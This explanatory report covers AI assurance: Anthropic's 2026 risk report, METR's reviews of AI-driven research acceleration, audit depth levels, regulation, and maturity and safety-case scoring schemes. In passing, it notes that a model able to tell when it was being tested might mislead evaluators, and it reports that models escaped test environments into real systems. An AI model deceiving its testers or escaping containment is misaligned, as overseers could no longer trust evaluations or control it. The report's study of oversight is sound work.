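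Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims. These include claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support the last of these, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour.

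In two of these sub-claims, Anthropic claims only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail together. For example, a model that could tell when people were testing it might have misled Anthropic both in the company's earlier experience and in the latest tests. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

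The section on automated research deals with a different danger, that AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI faster than people can manage the risks. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for this. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research;
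- the increase is plausibly due to AI doing research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote this threshold, had revised it since its first risk report, and judged for itself whether the threshold had been met. In August it said the threshold had not been met. Claude, its AI model, was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main software, which had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). Anthropic could no longer use its best tests of research skill to tell whether it had reached the threshold, because its models were already scoring at the top of the scale.

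### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

METR had already criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's first report, from February. In that section, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was not enough to establish it.

That evidence was mainly a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 had answered "no", and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The survey might also have looked just as reassuring if the model had been dangerous. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including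 its own tests of the model.

### What METR saw

METR had much more to work with in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and read the private version of the risk report. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

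METR's access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR could reanalyse the scores Anthropic provided for those models but could not rerun the tests that produced them.

### Why METR thought the report understated the acceleration

Anthropic's private report was less certain than its public one about how much AI was speeding up research. The public report said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

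"Less than two" accurately describes 1.97, but it would describe 1.2 equally well, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The threshold also includes progress that Anthropic expects, so an estimate just below two was a weak reason for saying that the company had not met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

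METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day, 5 November. It used Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast that score had risen before and after October 2025.

| Evidence | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Scores of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
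| The same scores, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores of models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The interval in the first row is too narrow, because it accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The figure for all developers is harder to interpret. METR thought it might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

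Even an exact doubling would not settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, so if the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That reading is reasonable because the second condition requires only a plausible link to AI, but other readings are possible.

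Anthropic soon moved closer to Cotra's view. At the start of November, it said in its S-1, the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in its current models.

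In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number, estimating that AI sped up their own work about 12 times. The polls are weak evidence, but they don't contradict METR's estimate. Cotra reasons that better research methods are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace means improving the methods two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and computing power stays the same, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

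### What readers could not see

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence the reviewers could and could not discuss. According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it also includes the analysis of what might slow progress down.

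Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were also commercially sensitive.

The first reason for the redactions is a serious one, because if very fast AI progress is dangerous, publishing a guide to achieving it could make AI less safe. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given deletion serves. They also leave readers relying on METR's judgement, which METR regretted. METR told readers where something was missing and whether it mattered, so they could at least see how much they had to take on trust.

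### Test reports and safety cases

Anthropic's section on misalignment comes close to a safety case, with claims, arguments, evidence and a list of reasons for doubt. It covers use of the models by the company and its customers, and the pathways by which harm might occur. Like the risk reports that Ryan Greenblatt prefers, it could have concluded that the risk was high. The section on automated research is less formal and mostly compares measurements and estimates with a threshold.

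Google DeepMind and OpenAI also judge models against capability thresholds that they set in advance. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before release if a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels". It publishes mostly test results against those levels. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards to an internal advisory group, which makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The public receives a system card. Neither company's publications amount to a safety case, because readers have to supply much of the argument.

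An outside reviewer can ask for some of the missing steps. When the nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it tested the model and also gave the company an "assurance checklist". METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. The answers helped connect a test score to a claim about the model, but METR had to trust OpenAI to answer honestly.

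Confidence in the testing itself also fell in 2026, after models from several companies got out of their test environments and into real systems.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" can mean that somebody read a report over a weekend or spent a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such reviews. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

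| Level | Time | Access | Main checks | Example of a conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an ordinary software connection, with the safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities, and a review of the documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
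| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the workings of key systems, training and test logs, records of computing use, safety cases, and staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, and confirming that the audited model is the one in use | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own release rules |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, and review of major decisions as the company makes them | The company has carried out no large training run in secret |
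| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus the hardware and tamper-evident records | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, and tests of the chips | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried hard to cheat |

The levels differ mostly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving the audit team. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a determined and well-funded attempt to cheat. Brundage and colleagues had in mind uses for it such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

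Higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well protected but miss an internal model with fewer restrictions and more powerful tools. Or the company might loosen a filter a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues call these "abstraction errors", in which people draw a false conclusion about the whole from a true finding about one part.

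They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced general-purpose AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment began soon. Some work for METR or other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have experience of doing audits and also stand to benefit from demand for them.

### Where METR's reviews fall

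METR's lightest review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They did no testing of their own, so the review falls below AAL-1. It can support a claim that the report's argument is sound if its facts are true.

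METR's work on GPT-5 fits AAL-1 better, since it tested a particular model and relied on the company's answers for much of the rest.

The November assessment is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its length, interviews and data on computing power are typical of AAL-2, and METR drew its own conclusions from internal records. But METR did not repeat Anthropic's tests on the unreleased models, and it looked closely at only one risk, not at the company's safety practices in general. METR took no fee from Anthropic, which is a stricter standard than AAL-2 requires. A single level doesn't show these differences, so a published audit should also describe the auditor's access, checks and independence separately.

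Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader, "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says that it can't veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, whereas for the November reviews it could redact anything not already public. If the new arrangement lets METR rerun tests and check which models are in use, later reviews could reach AAL-2, but they would fall short of AAL-3 unless METR could examine whatever it chose.

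### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies may redact material for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions. The law does not require an outside audit, so a company can comply by publishing its own account.

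Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could support a much deeper review than SB 53 does, but only if the office has people able to carry one out. METR says it gives the office technical help.

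The two systems also differ in the risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues found that the EU's code of practice for these models fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI. SB 53 fully covers only information security, and leaves out emotional dependence and similar harms.

American federal policy relies on voluntary promises. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standards to check the companies against. The hiring deadline also does not settle what the auditors will be allowed to see.

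Britain's House of Commons business committee addressed pre-release evidence and how to verify it in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*. The committee can press the government to act, but its report places no duty on developers.

### Independence, secrecy and the shortage of reviewers

A reviewer who depends on a company for access has a reason to soften its criticism. METR took no fee, but Anthropic could have refused its requests or declined to invite it back. The record so far is mildly encouraging, because METR criticised the February report and then received more access. But a company with something to hide might restrict access, and METR would have no right to insist on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing the terms of each audit, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and finding ways to pay auditors that do not depend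 on the company they examine.

The conflict between outside review and secrecy is easier to reduce than it seems, because a company can share a full report with a few readers without publishing it. Under the auditing proposal, the public would read a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would receive the full one. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena METR's unredacted assessment. A regulator with technical staff would probably be a better reader than a legislature, since it could question the evidence and keep it confidential. Not every review needs heavy redaction. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the reviewers said that, apart from what the report noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

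Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Leading developers spend far more than this on training their models, so cost is a bigger obstacle for small companies.

Finding the people may be harder. METR's autumn assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or half a year of one person's time, to study one risk at one company. If each of the six companies in the White House agreement had a similar review for each of four kinds of risk, twice a year, the 48 reviews would need about 25 full-time specialists. That is a small number, but these people would need to understand how the most advanced models are trained, and the companies under review want to hire the same people. Deeper audits would need many more. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at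 the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Reviews also have to keep up with the models. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace, they advanced as much in that time as they once did in more than seven months. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. If a finding is about a company's most capable model, there should be a new review when the company releases a stronger one to its own staff, even if the public never gets to use it.

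## How maturity in assurance is judged

An audit of an AI model goes out of date when the model changes, so buyers and regulators also want to know whether the organisation behind it can do the work well again. They usually call this "maturity", but the word has several meanings, and mixing them up can make a system look safer than it is.

Engineers call a technology mature when it works reliably outside the laboratory. NASA's technology readiness levels, for example, run from 1, for an observed basic principle, to 9, for equipment that has worked on a real mission. Evidence for a claim can also be mature, once it includes good studies of ordinary use as well as the developer's own tests. Assurance maturity is how far an organisation's assurance practice is repeatable, evidenced, independently checked and kept up to date. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, by contrast, measure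 the depth of an outside audit.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Epic's original sepsis model, for example, was widely used while the evidence for it was poor. A hospital with excellent practices might have tested it locally and refused to switch it on. Good practice makes people more likely to discover in time that a product is unsafe, though it can't make the product safe.

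### From software contractors to AI

The practice of scoring organisations in this way comes from software engineering. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense wanted to know which contractors could be relied on to deliver working software, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Capability Maturity Model to help it decide. The 1993 version has five levels:

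- Initial: success depends on the efforts of individuals, and results are unpredictable.
- Repeatable: managers track cost, schedule and function, so a team can repeat an earlier success on a similar project.
- Defined: the whole organisation follows a documented process.
- Managed: the organisation measures its process and the quality of its products.
- Optimizing: it uses those measurements to keep improving.

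The model is based on the reasonable idea that one good result may be luck, while a good process makes the next result more predictable. But predictable software is not necessarily safe. A contractor at the top level could deliver a program on time, with few bugs, that correctly implements a dangerous specification.

### A scorecard for outside assessors

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a scheme for assessors from outside the organisation being assessed. The assessor first finds the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities that the system affects. A responsibility matrix then records how involved each role was at each stage of the system's life, from deciding what problem to solve through to monitoring. The assessor can then see whom to question about what.

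After the interviews, the assessor collects data, code, models and documents, and fills in a maturity matrix. It covers 41 topics and scores each one twice, once for the process people followed and once for what came out of it. The scores run from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"). For the topic of responding to harm, they look roughly like this:

| Score | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
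| 1, lagging | The team has not considered what to do if the model causes harm | There is no system for responding or for switching the model off |
| 2, basic | The team has considered a few responses, but perhaps not switching the model off | A procedure for returning to an earlier version exists, but perhaps nobody has tested it |
| 3, intermediate | The team has a plan for the likeliest and most serious situations | The team has tested the procedure and given people roles, and alerts are automatic |
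| 4, industry-leading | The plan covers a wide enough range of situations | Monitoring is also in real time, and logs record incidents, decisions and results |

The assessor then converts these scores into a rating for each stage. A stage gets a rating of 1 if the assessor lacked the access needed to score any topic, 2 if any topic is lagging, 3 if the lowest score is basic, and 4 if every score is intermediate or better. The lowest-rated stage sets the rating for the whole system.

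This rule prevents a company from hiding poor monitoring behind excellent modelling, or from gaining by withholding documents. But it is very blunt, because a system with one lagging score gets the same overall rating as a system with 82. Since the topics count equally, missing records of how the team made its decisions can lower the rating as much as a missing off switch. Anyone using the rating would also need to see the matrix behind it.

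Kim and colleagues tried the scheme on two real systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. They interviewed four employees there. A designer recalled "building something that no one was asking for", and a leader described pressure to show that the business was doing something with AI. The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed seven people about it, and one of the staff meant to use it said they had no way to find out how it affected people afterwards.

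Problems like these would not appear in an accuracy score, so the interviews were useful. But the team collected no data, model results or documents from either system. Under a strict reading of the team's own rule, both systems should have received the lowest rating, for inadequate access. The interviews at the private firm had also helped shape the matrix, so that trial was not an independent test of it. Nobody from the affected communities took part in either trial. Most of the six outside experts thought the scheme would be usable. One of them, a company lawyer, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

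### A scale that rewards automation

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, start from a different worry, which is that AI agents now appear and change too quickly for people to audit them by hand. They borrow the term "posture" from computer security, where it means a continuously updated picture of whether an organisation's protections are working. Their scale has six levels:

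| Level | What a framework at this level provides |
|---|---|
| 0, ad hoc | No defined process |
| 1, document-centric | Principles or checklists, with static documents as evidence |
| 2, structured | Defined risks, controls and roles, but people still gather most of the evidence by hand |
| 3, machine-ingestible | Formats that let software collect or evaluate some of the evidence |
| 4, posture-ready | Reusable sets of claims and thresholds, continuous evidence and automatic checks |
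| 5, ecosystem | Results that organisations can share, and audits that AI agents can carry out |

The scale rates published assurance frameworks, not the organisations that use them. Each framework gets separate levels for governance, operations and audit, based only on what it supplies. A framework that tells a company to keep a risk register gets no credit for this unless it includes a template or a required structure for one. Lupo and colleagues scored 13 frameworks, and none reached level 4 in all three areas. The widely used risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, got 2 for governance, 1 for operations and 0 for audit. Lupo and colleagues then gave their own framework 4 in all three areas. They acknowledge that the scale could favour their framework because they designed both.

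Defining maturity as automation makes sense for an agent that exists for a few seconds, but less so for a hospital tool that changes twice a year. Careful review by experienced staff may be worth more for such a tool than continuous automatic checks.

Their worked example shows another difficulty, which is that a firm can pass overall while failing one of its thresholds. A fictitious firm is trying out Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and its board wants an overall score of at least 80%. Data protection counts for 60% of the total and scores 85%. Resistance to misuse counts for the other 40% and scores 77%, below its own 80% threshold. The overall score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 77 = 81.8%, so the firm passes with a status of "Green with Exceptions".

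Half of the misuse score came from a simulated attack that got past the assistant in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Because the scores are averaged, the firm would still have passed with the attack succeeding 84% of the time if data protection had scored 100% and the other misuse controls had stayed the same. TAIP requires the firm to record and fix the failed part, but a busy director may still remember only that the result was green.

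### Maturity measured against possible harm

Unlike these two schemes, *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) requires more maturity where more is at stake. It covers machines that AI controls, such as robots and driverless cars. It builds on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, which it divides into 159 questions. For each question, an assessor first decides whether the organisation conforms to the standard.

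The assessor then scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five dimensions: whether people can trace decisions and responsibilities, whether staff follow the practice, whether anyone monitors it, whether problems lead to improvements, and whether the practice connects the relevant parts of the system. Fixed rules turn these scores into one of five levels based on the Capability Maturity Model. Other rules set a target level, which is higher when failure could do more harm. The gap between the current and target levels shows how much work remains, and the method also identifies which score is keeping the practice from reaching a higher level.

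Surve and colleagues tried this on Meridian Robotics, an invented company with a fleet of mobile robots. Meridian has a well-tested emergency stop, but nobody monitors how well its AI models perform in service. Its management system also leaves out the wireless network that carries stop commands to the robots. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions (90%), but only 49 of those 143 practices (34%) had high average scores for monitoring, improvement and connection. With other reasonable cut-offs, the share was between 22% and 46%.

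These percentages don't measure how common the gap is in real companies, because the researchers wrote Meridian's records themselves. But they show that an organisation can satisfy a standard while doing little to check whether its controls work.

The researchers also applied the method to the public record of the Cruise crash in San Francisco. They could answer only 51 of the questions, and 50 of those answers were failures, as one would expect from documents about an accident. The exercise was more useful for locating the problems. The wheels did the physical harm, but the weaknesses were in how the car perceived the woman and chose its next movement, how people supervised it remotely and how the company communicated. The researchers rated both the communication failure and the decision to pull over at the lowest maturity level, against a target of "managed".

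| Scheme | Effect of one weak area | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | It limits the overall rating | Interviews about two real systems, and six experts' opinions |
| Lupo and colleagues | It lowers an average and appears as an exception | The designers' scoring of their own framework, and one fictitious firm |
| Surve and colleagues | It appears as a gap between the actual and target levels | One invented company, and public documents about Cruise |

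The Carnegie Mellon scheme is the only one of these that researchers have tried with people working on real systems, but they studied decisions already made. Nobody has yet followed organisations over time to see whether those with higher scores have fewer failures.

### Confidence in a single safety case

A mature organisation can still write a weak safety case, so reviewers must also decide how far to trust each one. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, gives them a way to do this. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single number can capture confidence, and that reviewers should consider the strength of the evidence and reasoning, the defeaters people looked for and how they dealt with them, and the doubts that remain.

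They hold the argument to a high standard, which they call indefeasibility. The safety case's writers must search for defeaters until they are confident that no credible new information would overturn the claim. They must also keep the defeaters in the case after answering them. In the safety case for CrackSort, the footbridge program, the objection about wet concrete would stay beside the test of the app that rejects wet photographs. If the council later bought a new app, a reviewer would see at once that the old objection might apply again. Some doubts will remain unanswered, and somebody has to accept those deliberately and in writing.

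A safety case can be much less certain than each of the claims it depends on. Suppose it needs ten claims to be true, and its writers are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Real claims are seldom independent, because the same mistake can affect several of them. For example, the same two doctors may have labelled all the test data, or every test may have used the same out-of-date version of the model. The chance that all ten claims are true would be 95% if they could only fail together, and 50% if no two could fail at once. So even if each of the writers' figures is right, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

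Shared mistakes do more damage when pieces of evidence are meant to support each other, as when several prescription checks rely on the same wrong allergy list. Two independent tests that each have a 5% chance of missing a dangerous fault will both miss it only once in 400 times, but if they rely on the same flawed data, they could both miss it once in 20. A reviewer therefore learns more by asking what the tests have in common than by checking the calculation.

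In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an advanced AI model could not help with serious cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, but the attempt helped them improve the safety case. They also proposed ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first and to explain the remaining uncertainty to executives.

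To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. They used language models in place of the experts, which makes the exercise cheap to repeat and leaves a record of the reasoning. But language models are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training and experience.

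### Scoring a hospital

An invented hospital shows how these ideas might work together. Northmoor Hospital uses an AI tool to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and move suspected cases to the front of the radiologists' queue. An assessor wants to score five areas of its practice and asks for a document or record in each:

| Area | Immature | Developing | Mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The supplier's brochure, with accuracy figures from other hospitals | A report of a silent test on Northmoor's own X-rays | The same report, and a follow-up study of how quickly patients received treatment |
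| Integration | A certificate of installation | A hazard log that covers the queue, the record system and night shifts | The same log, with the results of drills in which the tool failed |
| Accountability | A policy that makes "the digital team" responsible | A named person's signed acceptance of the residual risk | The same acceptance, and the record of a drill in which that person switched the tool off |
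| Data protection | The supplier's general privacy policy | An impact assessment dated before the tool went into use | The same assessment, a list of what it changed, and checks of the access and deletion logs |
| Updating | No record of which version is running | A log of versions and of the supplier's notices | The same log, with a test result for every update and a limit at which the hospital stops using the tool |

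The immature documents could come from almost any hospital. Those in the middle column are specific to Northmoor, and the mature ones also record what happened when somebody tested an arrangement or acted on it.

Northmoor does well on effectiveness, accountability and data protection, where it can produce everything in the right-hand column. It is still developing on integration, because it has a good hazard log but has never practised for a network failure at night. It is immature on updating, because the supplier replaced the model in April and the hospital found out from a newsletter in June.

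If a mature area earns three points, a developing area two and an immature area one, Northmoor scores 12 out of 15, or 80%. That would just satisfy the board of the firm in the Copilot example. If the weakest area determines the overall rating, Northmoor is immature. The assessor could instead set targets according to possible harm. A collapsed lung can kill within hours, so it would be reasonable to expect mature practice in all five areas. Northmoor would then be one step short on integration and two steps short on updating. If the tool only sorted old X-rays for a teaching collection, "developing" might be good enough.

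The average is the least useful of these results because it treats the areas as separate. Northmoor's excellent study of effectiveness tested the model that the supplier replaced in April, so poor updating has also made the best score in the table unreliable. The assessor should lower the effectiveness score until the hospital repeats the test. Setting a target for each area, without publishing a total, would give managers a clearer idea of what to do next.

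### Safety cases that update themselves

Some of the updating could be automatic. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes storing each safety claim as a machine-readable record. The record contains the property claimed, the measurement method, the result, the conditions, and a link to the evidence and the exact version tested. When a developer changes a component, software would identify the claims that depend on it and recheck them.

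Zhao illustrates the method with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95%, and the developer adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The software takes a weighted average and lowers the accuracy claim to 92%. After release, another program checks a sample of live answers. The error rate rises from 2% to 5%, above the 3% limit, so the system alerts an engineer. Because the rate is also above 4%, the system automatically restores the previous version.

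This works like a safety performance indicator for a driverless car, except that the software also acts on the result. It could have warned Northmoor in April that its test report no longer matched the model in use. But people still need to think about the response. The extra errors probably arose because users had begun to ask about topics the documents covered poorly. The previous version would face the same questions, so restoring it might not help. The 92% figure also depends on what users ask. It is accurate only if they draw on all the documents equally. If most of them ask about the new material, accuracy will be closer to 80%.

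The chatbot is an illustrative example and was not trialled in a working company. Zhao accepts that some judgements can't be reduced to a measurement, and suggests that the system wait for a signed human review before approving them.

### The buyer has to be able to read it

An excellent safety case does little good if the customer can't tell it from a poor one. British security agencies increasingly buy AI from companies that know far more about the product than the agencies do. Powell and Oswald (2024) studied this problem for the Alan Turing Institute in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, using interviews with 28 people and an industry workshop.

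One proposal is for the supplier and the agency to fill in a structured "system card" together. The completed card is the assurance case, unlike the system cards that AI developers publish. It covers the system's purpose, legal basis, supply chain, performance, security and ethics, and the plans for monitoring and review. The supplier can describe the training data, for example, while the agency usually has to test performance itself because the supplier can't fully reproduce the conditions of use.

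Someone at the agency then has to judge the result, and Powell and Oswald think this is too much for one person or one discipline. A statistician may see that a tool with good overall accuracy performs poorly for one group, a lawyer may notice that the agency has no right to use the data, and an intelligence analyst may know that colleagues will use the tool for something else. One interviewee suggested that a board with mixed skills advise a senior officer, who would make the decision. Others warned that people with these skills are scarce and that a board might not have time to review every system.

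Reviewers also need to notice what a document leaves out. Suppliers tend to promote their products, and existing model and system cards often mix claims with evidence. For example, "We tested the system thoroughly for bias" is a claim. A skilled buyer would ask for the figures behind it, but a less skilled buyer might accept it without asking. *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), the shorter policy brief from the same project, warns that assurance can easily become a rubber-stamping exercise if the buyer's scrutiny is weak. The agency could then be worse off than with no safety case, because its staff would trust the system more.

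Agencies need access to evidence as well as the skill to assess it, so the proposals include contract terms that oblige suppliers to share it. Interviewees also wanted independent test results and visits to suppliers. Agencies benefit from deciding in advance what would rule a product out, such as a supplier's refusal to reveal where the training data came from, because saying no is harder after a year of work on a purchase.

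Northmoor has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its maturity depends partly on whether anyone at the hospital can read the supplier's safety case critically. A good way to find out is to ask which of the supplier's claims the hospital has rejected or sent back.

The proposals still need testing. Powell and Oswald worked through hypothetical cases and recommended trials on real purchases. Their study is good evidence of the difficulties buyers report, but it does not show that the new card would solve them.

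### Do maturity scores reward paperwork?

The flawed Nimrod safety case had a hazard log and an independent adviser's approval, which suggests that a maturity score could measure how well people write documents. The Carnegie Mellon matrix gives some grounds for this concern. It includes documentation as a separate topic at every stage, and several of its "outcomes" are further practices. For instance, the top outcome score for monitoring requires working alerts and regular interviews with users, but not evidence that the monitoring has ever caught a fault. Kim and colleagues recognise that companies may use the scheme for "performative compliance" and suggest that publishing reports regularly might discourage it.

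The problem is likely to get worse once money depends on the score. If hospitals buy only from suppliers at level 3, suppliers will learn to write what assessors look for, and consultants will sell them templates. A small company with careful engineers and few written procedures could lose a contract to a worse company with a large compliance department.

Assessors still need records, since an outsider has no other way to check what happened last year. They can choose records that are hard to produce without doing the work, such as a report on a 3 a.m. shutdown drill that lists what went wrong. Records of events that set the organisation back, such as a failed test or a postponed launch, are better evidence still. Assessors should also check a few records directly, for example by asking a night nurse to show them how to turn the tool off.

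Finding out whether the scores predict safety would be harder. Comparing incident counts at high-scoring and low-scoring hospitals could give the wrong answer, because a hospital with good monitoring will notice and report more of its mistakes. Researchers could instead plant the same fault in a test copy of the tool at each hospital, away from patients, and measure how long the staff take to find it. If staff at the high-scoring hospitals were no quicker, critics would have a strong case that the scores were measuring paperwork.
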